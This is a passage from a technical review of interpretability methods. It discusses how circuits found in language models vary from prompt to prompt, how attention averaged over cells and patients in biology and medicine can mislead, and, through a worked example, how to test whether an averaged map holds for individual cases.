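A circuit for a variant is still an average over hundreds of prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) instead traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards. When a head attends from one token to another, the method splits the two tokens' vectors into the contributions of earlier components. It removes the most influential contributions, one at a time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become edges of the circuit, and the method then repeats these steps for the heads that supplied them.

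The researchers traced the circuits for indirect-object prompts, varying the wording and the order of the names. In "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave the ball to", the answer is Anna, the first name mentioned, but Anna comes second if the sentence begins "When Tom and Anna". The researchers then grouped the prompts by how much their circuits overlapped.

GPT-2's circuits fell into two clean clusters, one for each order of the names, and the prompts' wording made no clear difference within them. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller clusters based on wording. Circuits for the same task can therefore group differently in different models, so a researcher can't choose the right groups from the prompts alone.

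In GPT-2, both clusters used head 9 of layer 9 to copy the answer, but earlier components directed it to the answer with different information. When the answer was the second name, four heads marked that name with a signal that an automatic labelling program described as the second item in a pair. When the answer was the first name, the signals were more general cues about repetition and parallel structure. A list of components would include the same head in both cases and would not show this difference. The descriptions come from a language model, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive but not conclusive.

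To summarise a cluster, they pick the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others instead of averaging them. Unlike a mean, this representative is always the circuit of an actual prompt, although the circuits of other prompts in the cluster may still differ from it.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found the same dependence on templates with a different method. They scored the edges of GPT-2 small separately for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether a verb agrees with its subject. The templates split into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in endlessly many ways.

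They also describe a case where this matters for controlling a model. They found a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt, but when they used it on another prompt, the model came to favour singular verbs. Training models with fewer non-zero parameters did not clearly help, because circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks.

### How the size of the parts affects the answer

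Whether prompts share a circuit also depends on how finely a researcher divides the model. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for 1,000 separate prompts in each of six tasks. Each circuit contained the top 10% of parts for its prompt. They then listed the parts that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits and measured how much of each prompt's circuit the list covered.

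The list covered a median of 88.6% of a prompt's circuit when the parts were attention heads and whole MLPs, but only 3.9% when the parts were single neurons within the MLPs. A researcher could therefore conclude from the same models that prompts share most of their circuits or almost none of them, depending on the choice of parts.

The higher figure is less informative than it looks, because circuits for different tasks contained mostly the same MLPs. On average, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks.

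The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. At the level of heads and MLPs, the circuits two methods found for the same task had an average overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.23, while the circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Before attributing a difference between circuits to the prompts, a researcher needs to know how much circuits differ between prompts of the same kind.

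### Different circuits that do the same job

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Their task was to continue a repeated sequence of random words, as in "A B C D … A B C", where the answer is D. They varied only how common the words were in the models' training text. They used four frequency groups and one mixed group, drew three sets of prompts from each, and ran five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. They found the circuits with ACDC, a method that removes an edge whenever corrupting it changes the output by less than a threshold.

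The circuits differed a lot in structure. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, the average overlap was 0.366 between circuits for different word groups and only 0.385 between circuits from separate draws of the same group. Most of the difference between circuits therefore did not come from word frequency.

To see whether the remaining difference affected what the circuits do, the researchers took the edges common to all five word groups as a core. They added further edges from one group's circuit and measured the gain in accuracy on that group and on the others:

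$$\text{transfer efficiency}=\frac{\text{mean gain on the other groups}}{\text{gain on its own group}}$$

In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own group and by 0.733 on the others, so the transfer efficiency was 97%. It ranged from 81% to 97% across the models. (The paper describes the added edges as unique to one group. But the gains equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit in every model, so they seem to include every edge outside the core.)

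The researchers also swapped the model's internal vectors between prompts. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped vector at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same group. They conclude that a difference in structure is not enough to show a difference in mechanism.

Good transfer on this task is informative only if the test can fail, so Makou and colleagues built another task with two known mechanisms. A cue at the start of each prompt determines whether a small transformer should copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Ablations in six trained models confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and using the table depended on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly between draws, but transfer efficiency between the two rules was −6%. This shows that the test can detect different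 mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

The evidence is less clear for individual prompts. In the four larger models, two circuits were either both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. But these models' circuits averaged between 88% and 96% accuracy on their own word groups, and two circuits that accurate would agree on 79% to 92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. The agreement rates therefore don't show that two circuits succeed on the same prompts, though they also give no sign of a special advantage for circuits from the same group.

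Transfer also sometimes worked better in one direction than the other. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for common words correctly answered 71.7% of prompts with rarer words, while circuits for rarer words correctly answered 92.1% of prompts with common words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger. One-way transfer can therefore occur even when the mechanism is probably the same. Circuit size can't explain the 86 one-way pairs that Rai and colleagues found, because they compared circuits of equal size.

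Circuits for the same task can differ almost completely even when the prompts are identical. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit for the indirect-object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. With either circuit, the model ranks the right name above the wrong one every time.

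Removing either circuit lowered accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing would give, although more than 90% of the other circuit's edges were still in place. Finding two circuits therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 has two complete, independent backups. The search may also have found combinations of GPT-2's parts that can do the task but that the full model doesn't rely on.

The same kind of redundancy occurs among the neurons that affect a single answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studies two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the answer, "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they take when the model answers only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", above the final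 one.

Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. The groups also worked on rephrased versions of the same question but had much weaker effects on other questions. These neurons are therefore fairly specific to a question, but no single subset of them is the only circuit for it.

### When the faithfulness ratio divides by almost nothing

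A circuit found from averages can have a good faithfulness ratio over a whole dataset and extremely bad ratios on some prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that most of these extreme values come from how the ratio is defined, so an extreme value alone isn't clear evidence that the average fails to describe that prompt.

They measure unfaithfulness as the distance of the ratio from its ideal value of 1:

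$$U=|1-f|=\frac{|Q_C-Q_G|}{|Q_G|}$$

*Q* is how far the preference for the right answer rises when the corrupted prompt becomes the original one, measured in the circuit (*C*) and in the full model (*G*). Suppose a circuit gives these results on two prompts:

| Prompt | Change in the full model | Change in the circuit | Gap | Ratio | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.050 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
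| Second | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.040 | 21 | 20 |

The circuit is slightly closer to the full model on the second prompt, but its unfaithfulness there is 320 times as large because the denominator is only 0.002. A prompt like this can dominate an average of ratios, just as it can dominate an average of contribution weights.

For one of the verb prompts, unfaithfulness was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges but rose to around 80 with larger circuits, even though a larger circuit should come closer to the full model.

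When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, the unfaithfulness still varied greatly, so averaging the edge scores was not the main cause of the variation. Unfaithfulness tended to be highest where the full model's change was small, although the gap itself tended to grow with that change.

They also explain why small changes are harder to reproduce in relative terms. When the model responds strongly to a prompt, the most important edges contribute much more than usual, while the minor edges hardly change. If the edges in a circuit contribute 0.76 and those outside it 0.04, the circuit misses 5% of the total. When the response is weaker, the two groups might contribute 0.06 and 0.03, and the circuit misses a third.

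This is why a huge ratio doesn't prove that a circuit has failed. But if the full model prefers the right verb by only 0.02, a gap of 0.04 can be enough to change the answer, so a small gap doesn't prove that the circuit explains the prompt. A researcher making a claim about one prompt should report the full model's change, the circuit's change and whether the two give the same answer.

It also helps to compare a circuit's faithfulness score with the scores of randomly built circuits, which may not be 0. *Query Circuits* (2025), which finds circuits for single prompts, uses a different faithfulness score. On two sets of exam questions, random circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on it.

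Small denominators probably don't explain the transfer failures that Rai and colleagues found. They used only tasks that each model does reasonably well, and they compared both circuits on the same test prompts.

### Which results conflict, and what would settle them

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies change different things and measure different things:

| Study | What differs between the prompts | Overlap of the circuits | Transfer |
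|---|---|---|---|
| Franco and colleagues | Order of names, wording | Separate clusters | No test |
| Wu and colleagues | Template | Almost none between two groups | One example of failure |
| Rai and colleagues | Complexity, syntax, subject matter | Median of 0.45 to 0.55 | Both ways in 43 of 136 pairs |
| Makou and colleagues | Frequency of the words | Average of 0.37 to 0.76 | Efficiency of 81% to 97% |

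The good transfer in the last row doesn't contradict the failures in the row above it, because a model can use the same mechanism for rare and common words but a different one when the sentence structure changes. The last row also shows that overlap is a poor guide to transfer. Among the variants Rai and colleagues studied, pairs that transferred both ways had a median overlap of 0.54, almost the same as the 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way.

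Wu and colleagues infer from low overlap between circuits that models use redundant algorithms for the same task, but Makou and colleagues reject that inference unless a transfer test supports it. Makou's position is stronger as a general rule, because Chen's team found circuits that barely overlapped even when the prompts were identical. But random variation between runs does not convincingly explain the low overlap between the two template groups in GPT-2 small, because it should have lowered the overlap within each group too.

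Evidence from Pythia-1B suggests that some circuits for verb agreement work across sentence forms. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found that 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the model's information about the subject's number. They identified this circuit using sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is" and report that it also works for other sentence forms and for text from Wikipedia. This result and the one from GPT-2 small can both be correct, because the models differ and this study tested whether a circuit works on other sentences, not whether circuits overlap.

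The test that Makou and colleagues used would help to settle the question for the two name orders in GPT-2:

1. Find several circuits of equal size for each name order, from separate samples of prompts.
2. Take the edges common to both orders as the core.
3. Add the remaining edges of one order's circuit to the core and measure the gain on both orders.
4. Repeat with the other order's edges, and with the same number of random edges.

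If the added edges help both orders about equally, the structural difference probably doesn't matter. If they help only their own order, as in the task with the cue, the model uses different mechanisms for the two orders. The test should keep only the chosen edges intact. Many studies instead keep every connection that leaves a chosen component. In the Pythia models, this raised the core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, and it could hide a failure to transfer.

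A circuit that transfers to new prompts may supply only a nearly constant signal that the model needs, rather than information about the answer. Researchers need to check for this, for example by swapping in values from other prompts. In a separate experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities. This reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, and by 24% on ten new questions. But giving the neurons their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. They supplied a nearly constant signal, with no sign of information about any particular city.

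A transfer score is an average, so it can be good even when the circuit fails on some prompts. Researchers should therefore also report how often the transferred circuit gives a different answer from the full model.

### Grouping the prompts before averaging

If different prompts need different circuits, an obvious remedy is to group the prompts before averaging. Rai and colleagues do this with DCD-Cluster. For each prompt, the method scores the edges, marks the smallest set that holds 99% of the total score, and compresses the marks into 20 numbers. A standard clustering algorithm then groups prompts with similar numbers, and the researcher finds one circuit for each group in the usual way.

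The method worked well when the dataset mixed two tasks. In GPT-2, it split a mixture of indirect-object and sequence prompts into seven groups without using task labels, and each group contained prompts from only one task. The circuits for one task had high faithfulness on that task and faithfulness close to zero on almost all prompts from the other. Random groups of prompts gave circuits that worked on both tasks, which again hid the difference between the tasks' circuits.

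Within a single task, the results were weaker. For the 7 pairs of variants whose circuits transferred in neither direction, all the indirect-object prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. But clustering produced circuits that clearly covered different variants for only four of the seven pairs, with a weaker pattern for a fifth. Random groups showed this separation for two. For all the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

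The researchers also set the number of groups within a task to the known number of variants, because the automatic rule produced too many. Someone studying real text wouldn't know that number. A group also may not correspond to a mechanism. Two of the GPT-2 groups were mostly prompts with letters instead of names, but only one of the two groups' circuits was most faithful on such prompts. Edge scores can differ even when the mechanism is the same, for the same reasons circuits can, so each group needs its own transfer test.

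*Beyond Patching* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It combines the gradients from several paraphrases of a prompt, keeps the directions they share and treats the rest as noise caused by the wording. This should give a more stable circuit, but it could also discard a mechanism that the model uses for only one wording.

Clustering is also hard to apply to a new case, because Rai and colleagues have no settled way to assign a new prompt to a group. If the hospital found three circuits for its 1,000 referral letters, it would still need to find out which one, if any, reproduces the model's urgency score for a new letter on the doctor's desk.

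## Attention averaged over cells and patients

Circuit researchers usually write their own prompts, so they know how the prompts differ. Biologists and medical researchers average attention over cells and patients, and they often don't know in advance how those differ. Someone may then use the average to choose a drug target or plan an operation.

### From attention to a gene network

Single-cell sequencing measures how active thousands of genes are in individual cells. Models such as scGPT and Geneformer treat a cell as a sentence and its genes as words, so their attention heads produce a table of weights between genes for every cell. Researchers pool these tables over many cells and interpret the highest pooled weights as a regulatory network, a map of which genes turn others up or down.

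In *Harnessing the Power of Single-Cell Large Language Models with Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning*, He, Fei and colleagues (2025) used attention to compare groups of cells. They averaged attention over heads, used the result to measure each gene's significance in a group, and subtracted one group's scores from another's. Using an adapted version of scGPT on immune cells from a COVID-19 dataset, they picked out two genes, *CEBPD* and *SCART1*, which they suggest may help to regulate one type of T cell. This is a claim about a group of cells. The differences in attention also correlated closely with ordinary differences in gene activity, so it is unclear how much attention added.

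*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined both pooling attention scores over cells and reading them as gene regulation.

### How pooling dilutes a score

Suppose the activity of a regulator and its target rises and falls together in *n*₁ of *N* cells, with a correlation of ρ₁, and is unrelated in the rest. Kendiukhov approximates the pooled score as

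$$\rho_{\text{pool}}\approx\frac{n_1}{N}\,\rho_1$$

If the correlation is 0.6 in 200 of 1,000 cells, the pooled score is 0.12. This is the same dilution as for a token that is rarely present. Adding cells of other types lowers *n*₁/*N* and moves the score towards zero, but adding cells in the same proportions leaves the score unchanged.

The formula assumes that each gene has the same average activity in every cell type. If both genes are more active in one type, pooling creates a correlation even when the genes are unrelated within each type. This is the same problem Robinson found with states and individuals, and it means that pooling can inflate a score as well as dilute it.

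### Scoring within cell states

The proposed remedy, Cell-State Stratified Interpretability (CSSI), has three steps:

1. Cluster the cells by how similar the model's internal vectors for them are. Each cluster is a stratum.
2. Score every pair of genes separately within each stratum.
3. Combine a pair's scores by taking their maximum or their mean.

With five strata of 200 cells, the pair in the example has a maximum of 0.6, but its mean is still 0.12. By the formula, then, only the maximum undoes the dilution. In one comparison, however, Kendiukhov found that the maximum and the mean performed about equally well. The benefit there may have come from removing differences in average activity between cell types, which both versions do.

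Taking a maximum could also let noise produce high scores, since more strata give each pair more chances of one. To check this, Kendiukhov assigned cells to strata at random. The results were worse than those from pooling, so the maximum alone does not produce the improvement.

The main result is that stratifying improved the recovery of known regulatory pairs by up to 1.85 times. The main text attributes this figure to human brain tissue, but the supplement lists the same ratio for simulated data. In that simulation of 600 cells in six states, the F1 score rose from 0.486 to 0.900 when the method received the true states. The methods section describes the scores within strata as correlations between genes, not attention weights.

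The clearest test on real attention used Geneformer and 497 human brain cells. It measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen known pair scores higher than a randomly chosen other pair, so 0.5 is chance:

| Layer | Pooled over cells | Best stratified score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.529 | 0.590 |
| 10 | 0.615 | 0.648 |
| 13 | 0.694 | 0.694 |

The largest gain in any of the 18 layers was 0.06, at layer 8, and layer 13, the best layer, gained nothing. Even these gains are probably overestimated, because the table uses whichever way of combining the strata worked best in each layer.

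Averaging over layers lowered the score more than averaging over cells did. The average over all layers scored 0.543, compared with 0.694 for layer 13 alone, although choosing layer 13 as the best of 18 inflates its score.

### A worse network from a better ranking

Biologists generally expect more cells to give a more reliable network. Kendiukhov tested this for scGPT on kidney cells in nine runs, using three model sizes with three random seeds each. Each run's network included the 100 highest-scoring targets of every gene. The reference was TRRUST, a database of known regulatory pairs.

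| Cells | Runs in which F1 fell from the previous size | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | – | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 9 of 9 | 0.93 |
| 3,000 | 7 of 9 | 0.93 |

With more cells, the network recovered fewer known pairs while the ranking as a whole improved. Both can happen because F1 depends only on which pairs make the top 100, while AUROC depends on the whole ranking. Suppose one known target drops from 90th to 110th place on its gene's list and another climbs from 1,500th to 500th. The network loses the first target and still excludes the second, so F1 falls. AUROC rises because the two targets gained a net 980 places.

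The F1 scores also depend on very few pairs, because TRRUST contains only 51 of the 3.7 million possible pairs in this dataset. The network has about 193,000 links, so its F1 would be only about 0.0005 even if it included all 51. The networks also became less reproducible with more cells. The average overlap (Jaccard index) between runs with different seeds fell from 0.56 at 200 cells to 0.29 at 1,000.

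Dilution could explain the fall in F1, because the larger samples contained more cell types. The number of cell types had a rank correlation of −0.76 with F1, but the number of cells rose too, so the correlation doesn't separate their effects.

A controlled experiment varied the number of cells and the number of cell types separately, using correlations between genes instead of attention. Adding cells without changing the mix of cell types made no clear difference, as the formula predicts. But when the number of cells stayed fixed, adding cell types improved the recovery of known pairs, contrary to the formula. Kendiukhov concludes that the failure is specific to attention. That may be right, but showing that dilution causes it would require the same experiment on attention scores.

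### Comparing attention with a gene's variance

Even a well-averaged attention score may not measure regulation. To test this, Kendiukhov used experiments in which biologists reduced the activity of one gene at a time and recorded which other genes became more or less active. If attention reflects regulation, those genes should have high attention scores with the gene that was suppressed.

The comparison included scores that need no model, such as how much each gene's activity varies between untreated cells. The table shows AUROC for K562, a line of leukaemia cells, and RPE1, a line of cells from the retina:

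| Basis of the prediction | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the target gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Mean, variance and share of zero readings | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to these three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

Variance did much better than attention, although it ranks the genes the same way in every experiment, regardless of which gene the biologists had reduced. This is like predicting that the symptom line matters in every referral letter without reading the letter. Such a ranking can do well because some genes change easily, whatever the intervention.

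The last row is more informative, because attention could be a poor predictor alone and still add something to other predictors. It added nothing in either type of cell. In K562, this test covered 280 experiments and 559,720 pairs of genes, and Kendiukhov evaluated each prediction on experiments left out of the fitting. More flexible models and tests on unseen target genes gave essentially the same result.

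For each gene that changed, another test selected five unchanged genes with a similar mean, variance and share of zero readings. On these matched genes, attention scored 0.609 in K562 and 0.568 in RPE1, and still added nothing to the simple features.

These results are also averages over experiments. In K562, attention had a mean AUROC of 0.704 with a standard deviation of 0.147, so it was much more useful for some reduced genes than for others. Attention could still add information for a few regulators even though it adds none overall.

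A gene can also change indirectly, through a long chain of effects, so attention's failure to predict the changes does not prove that it misses direct regulation. Kendiukhov acknowledges this, as well as the lack of a positive control showing that the tests can detect known regulation in a realistic setting.

Some evidence points the other way. In K562, attention at layer 15 recovered the pairs in TRRUST with an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.649 for correlation. Accounting for how strongly the two genes' activities correlate removed only 3% of attention's association with known pairs. But in a separate test at layer 13, accounting for simple properties of the individual genes lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.54. These results point more to properties of single genes than to co-expression, the property of pairs that the paper's title says attention captures.

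### Removing the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention recovered known regulatory pairs, then removed the highest-ranked ones and measured how well attention still predicted the experiments in K562:

| Heads removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 at random | 0.697 |

Removing the top heads never lowered the score by a statistically significant amount, but removing 20 random heads did. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. However, removing 50 random heads lowered the score by only 0.0002, so removing random heads does not have a consistent effect.

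The design may also explain much of the result. The starting score of 0.704 is the score for layer 13, which suggests that Kendiukhov measured attention there throughout. In a transformer, removing a head can only affect later steps, so removing heads from layers after 13 could not change this score. Many of the top-ranked heads are probably in those layers, since recovery of known pairs was highest in layers 15 and 16. Consistent with this explanation, removing every head in layer 14 changed nothing to four decimal places, and neither did removing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, which all come after layer 13's attention.

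Kendiukhov verified that the interventions changed the model's internal vectors, but a change in a late layer would pass that check without affecting layer 13. A better test would measure the model's own predictions of gene activity after each removal. The comparison with variance is therefore much stronger evidence against reading attention as regulation than the removal of heads.

### Cell types in which attention beat correlation

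Attention clearly beat correlation in RPE1 cells. Kendiukhov found a lead of 0.090 at layer 15 and 0.118 at layer 6, across more than 1,100 experiments. A biologist who tested only these two scores on these cells could reasonably conclude that Geneformer had learned something about regulation that correlation misses.

But part of attention's lead in RPE1 came from a drop in correlation's AUROC, from 0.703 in K562 to 0.658 in RPE1. At layer 15, attention scored almost the same in both cell lines (0.743 and 0.748), so its lead grew from 0.040 to 0.090 almost entirely because correlation fell. At layer 6, attention also improved, from 0.705 to 0.776. Variance beat both scores in RPE1 as well. Kendiukhov's explanation is that attention in RPE1 is a better stand-in for the properties of single genes, which fits the finding that adding attention to those properties improved the score by only 0.0001.

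In 77 experiments that increased a gene's activity in K562 cells instead of reducing it, attention did worse than correlation (0.55 against 0.65). Attention did better than correlation in neurons, and there was no clear difference in T cells, but each of those comparisons had only seven experiments.

Stratifying by cell state can therefore correct an average that mixes states, but it can't show that attention measures regulation. A score computed within one state still needs to outperform a simple baseline in that state.

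### Intensive care: an early averaged map

For years, medical researchers have published attention maps averaged over patients. An early example is *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events* (Kaji, Zech and colleagues, 2019), which trained recurrent networks on data from 56,841 intensive-care stays. For each of up to 14 days, the networks predicted whether a patient would have sepsis, have a heart attack or receive the antibiotic vancomycin.

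The researchers published maps averaged over patients alongside maps for three individuals. In the averaged map for heart attacks, the maximum haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells, received the most attention on the first day. For the one heart-attack patient shown, attention on the day of the attack focused on nitroglycerin, a heart drug. The two maps cover different days, so they don't show how unusual this patient was, but a doctor with only the averaged map would not have learned about the nitroglycerin.

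The way the model computes its weights also limits what both maps can show. For each variable, the weights sum to 1 over the days of the stay. Suppose haematocrit has a weight of 0.5 on the first day and nitroglycerin has 0.2. A larger share of haematocrit's attention is then on that day, but nitroglycerin could still have a larger effect on the prediction. The averages in Kaji and colleagues are evidence that attention tends to be concentrated early in the stay, but they are much weaker evidence about which variables matter most, even for the average patient.

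### Brain scans: one map for each cohort

In *Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI*, Juglan, Ligero and colleagues (2026) trained networks on scans from 34,918 people in UK Biobank to predict age and sex. They tested the networks on 12,472 other UK Biobank participants and on three outside groups of 108 to 319 people. For the best network, they multiplied each person's scan by the gradient of the prediction, averaged the resulting maps over each group, and displayed the average on one representative brain.

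The averaged maps looked similar in all four groups, with the highest values mainly in the brainstem and structures near the centre of the brain. Juglan and colleagues take this as a sign that the network may use general features of anatomy instead of quirks of one dataset. Averages are the right kind of evidence for this claim because it is about populations.

The evidence is limited, because a method can produce similar maps for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, gradient-times-input maps still showed the outline of the object. All brains share roughly the same outline, and the maps for age and sex also highlighted mostly the same regions. Averaging the maps from a randomised network would show how much of the agreement comes from anatomy and the method alone.

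Accuracy also differed between the groups, despite their similar maps. The average error in predicted age was 2.7 years in the UK Biobank test group but between 5.0 and 5.8 years in the outside groups. The reason for the larger errors is not obvious from the averaged maps.

The averages also can't establish which region determined one person's predicted age, because they don't show how much individual maps differ. Juglan and colleagues urge caution in interpreting the maps.

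### Lung tumours: weights that describe the cohort

The most careful wording is in *Transformer-Based PET/CT Fusion Enables Preoperative Prediction and Prognostic Stratification* (Zhu, Meng and colleagues, September 2026). The paper's model predicts whether a lung tumour has spread into the surrounding air spaces, which can affect how much of the lung a surgeon should remove. It combines four sets of images from PET scans, which show metabolic activity, and four from CT scans, which show structure.

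One PET set received an average of 0.20 of the attention over the training group, and one CT set received 0.18. The other six sets received about 0.08 to 0.12 each. Zhu and colleagues say that these weights describe the cohort's average pattern, and that they did not measure how the pattern varies between individuals or whether it is stable when the model is retrained.

They also explained individual predictions with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each set of images moves the output away from a reference value. For one patient whose tumour had spread, the largest positive contributions came from a different PET set (+1.13) and a different CT set (+0.42). For one patient whose tumour had not spread, the PET set with the highest average attention made the largest negative contribution (−1.34). These cases show why a surgeon shouldn't use the averaged weights to explain one patient's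 risk score. We can't tell from them how often the average misleads, because there are only two and because SHAP and attention measure different things.

Zhu and colleagues plot the mean weights with their standard errors, which show how precisely the means are known. The standard deviation, which measures the spread between tumours, is the standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of tumours. With 107 tumours in the training group, a standard error of only 0.01 would mean a standard deviation of about 0.10, half the largest mean weight. Their data therefore support their claim that the model on average gives somewhat more weight to two of the eight sets.

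### What a cohort map is good for

An averaged map is good for finding a problem that many cases share. In Kaji and colleagues, the maps showed that the network predicting vancomycin attended heavily to other antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection. The researchers warn that a model relying on such signs would just reflect doctors' earlier decisions. A developer could test whether the model relies on the antibiotic records by withholding them for test patients and measuring how much the predictions change. If they change a lot across the hospital, the problem is worth fixing even if the map is wrong about some patients.

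Cohort maps can also help a hospital compare scanners or notice that a model's behaviour has changed since an update. In biology, researchers can use them to choose which genes to test in the laboratory, where a wrong choice wastes an experiment but does not mislead a patient.

In images, averaging favours features that stay in the same place. Suppose every scan has a printed label in one corner, and the label gets 0.3 of the importance on every map. The tumour gets 0.6 but is equally likely to be in any of 20 places. The average map shows 0.3 for the corner and 0.03 for each place where a tumour can be. The label therefore stands out on the average map, although the tumour gets twice as much importance on every scan.

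A label that only one hospital uses can also be overlooked on the same map. If the label's average importance is 0.3 in that hospital's scans, and those scans make up 5% of the total, its average over all scans is 0.015, half that of each tumour site. Averaging each hospital's scans separately would show the 0.3 on that hospital's map.

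## How to check whether an averaged map holds for an individual case

Splitting scans by hospital brings an averaged map closer to the individual cases, but researchers still have to test whether it holds for any one of them. The test below has seven steps. The first is to write down a claim before looking at the cases, because a researcher who looks first can nearly always find a measure or a group of inputs that makes the average look right.

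All seven steps use the same invented example. A transformer labels film reviews as positive or negative, and each review contains one negation word, such as "not" or "never". One attention head's averaged map peaks on that word, so a researcher concludes that the head reads the negation. To check whether this holds for individual reviews, she draws 200 new ones at random.

### Step 1: Write a claim that one review can refute

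The researcher rewrites "the head attends to negation" as a claim about one review: "In this review, the head gives the negation word more weight than any other word, and the label depends on that word." A single review can refute this claim, but not the original, because an average allows exceptions. This keeps her from mistaking a claim about the average for a claim about a particular review.

She should also check that the "negation head" keeps that role on a different sample of reviews. Makou and colleagues used attention statistics to sort the heads of their Pythia models into roles, then compared the roles across separate samples of inputs. The roles agreed for 77% to 87% of heads. If a head's role changes with the sample, there is little point in testing that role review by review.

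### Step 2: Fix the quantity and the pass mark

Weights and contributions can rank the same words in opposite orders, so the researcher has to choose which to use before she sees the results. She chooses the attention weight and leaves out the first token and the punctuation, which often act as attention sinks. To test the second half of the claim, she will mask the negation word and see whether the label changes.

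A change of label is an all-or-nothing score, which can exaggerate a small effect or hide a large one, so she also records the probability of "positive". She decides all this in advance so that she can't pick whichever measure agrees with the averaged map.

### Step 3: Plot every case, not only the mean

The head's mean weight on the negation word is 0.50 across the 200 reviews. A histogram shows that the weight is close to 0.80 in 120 reviews and close to 0.05 in the other 80, so no review has a weight near the mean. Only in the first group does the negation word have the largest weight. An error bar on the mean would not have shown that there are two groups.

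### Step 4: Average within groups

A pass rate is also an average, so it can mix groups that behave differently. The researcher plans to compare short and long reviews, because a long review may express its verdict several times. If their pass rates differ greatly, she should base any claim about a new review on the rate for its length group.

### Step 5: Predict new cases and compare with a simple rule

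The negation word has the largest weight in the averaged map, and it also has the largest weight in 120 of the 200 new reviews, or 60%. Using new reviews matters because a head chosen for its striking map on one set of reviews will usually look less striking on another.

A success rate of 60% is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a rule that always picks the word after the first verb is right for 112 reviews, the averaged map is right for only eight more, and the head may be following sentence position instead of negation. This comparison exposes averages that predict well for an uninteresting reason, as when a gene's variance predicted experimental results better than attention did.

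### Step 6: Intervene on each case, with matched controls

The researcher masks the negation word in every review and counts the results:

| | Label changes | Label stays the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight on the negation word | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Largest weight elsewhere | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| **Total** | **90** | **110** | **200** |

Masking any word might affect the model's output, so as a control she masks another word in the same review, chosen at random from those of similar length, frequency and position. This changes the label in 16 reviews, compared with 90 for the negation word, so most of the effect comes from the negation word itself.

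A single review needs more than one control. Suppose she masks 19 control words one at a time, and masking the negation word changes the probability more than masking any of them. If negation words were no different from the controls, this would still happen by chance 1 time in 20, or in about 10 of the 200 reviews.

Masking also removes the word from the whole model, so to test this head alone, she leaves the word in place and blocks only the head's attention to it. Suppose this changes the label in 28 of the 70 reviews that passed both parts of the claim. In those 28, the label depended on the head's attention to the word. In the other 42, other heads may have carried the negation, or a backup component may have compensated for the blocked head.

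### Step 7: Report the share that passes and read the failures

The claim from step 1 holds in 70 of the 200 reviews, or 35%, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 42%. The researcher reports this figure beside the averaged map and then reads the reviews where the claim failed.

The two kinds of failure have different causes. In the 50 reviews where the head attended to the negation word but masking had no effect, the word may have been part of a phrase such as "not only", or other sentences may have determined the verdict. In the 20 reviews where masking mattered but the head's largest weight was elsewhere, other heads may have attended to the word, or this head may have got information about the negation from a neighbouring word's vector. Any pattern she notices while reading the failures is a hypothesis she has to test on new reviews.

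### What the researcher may claim

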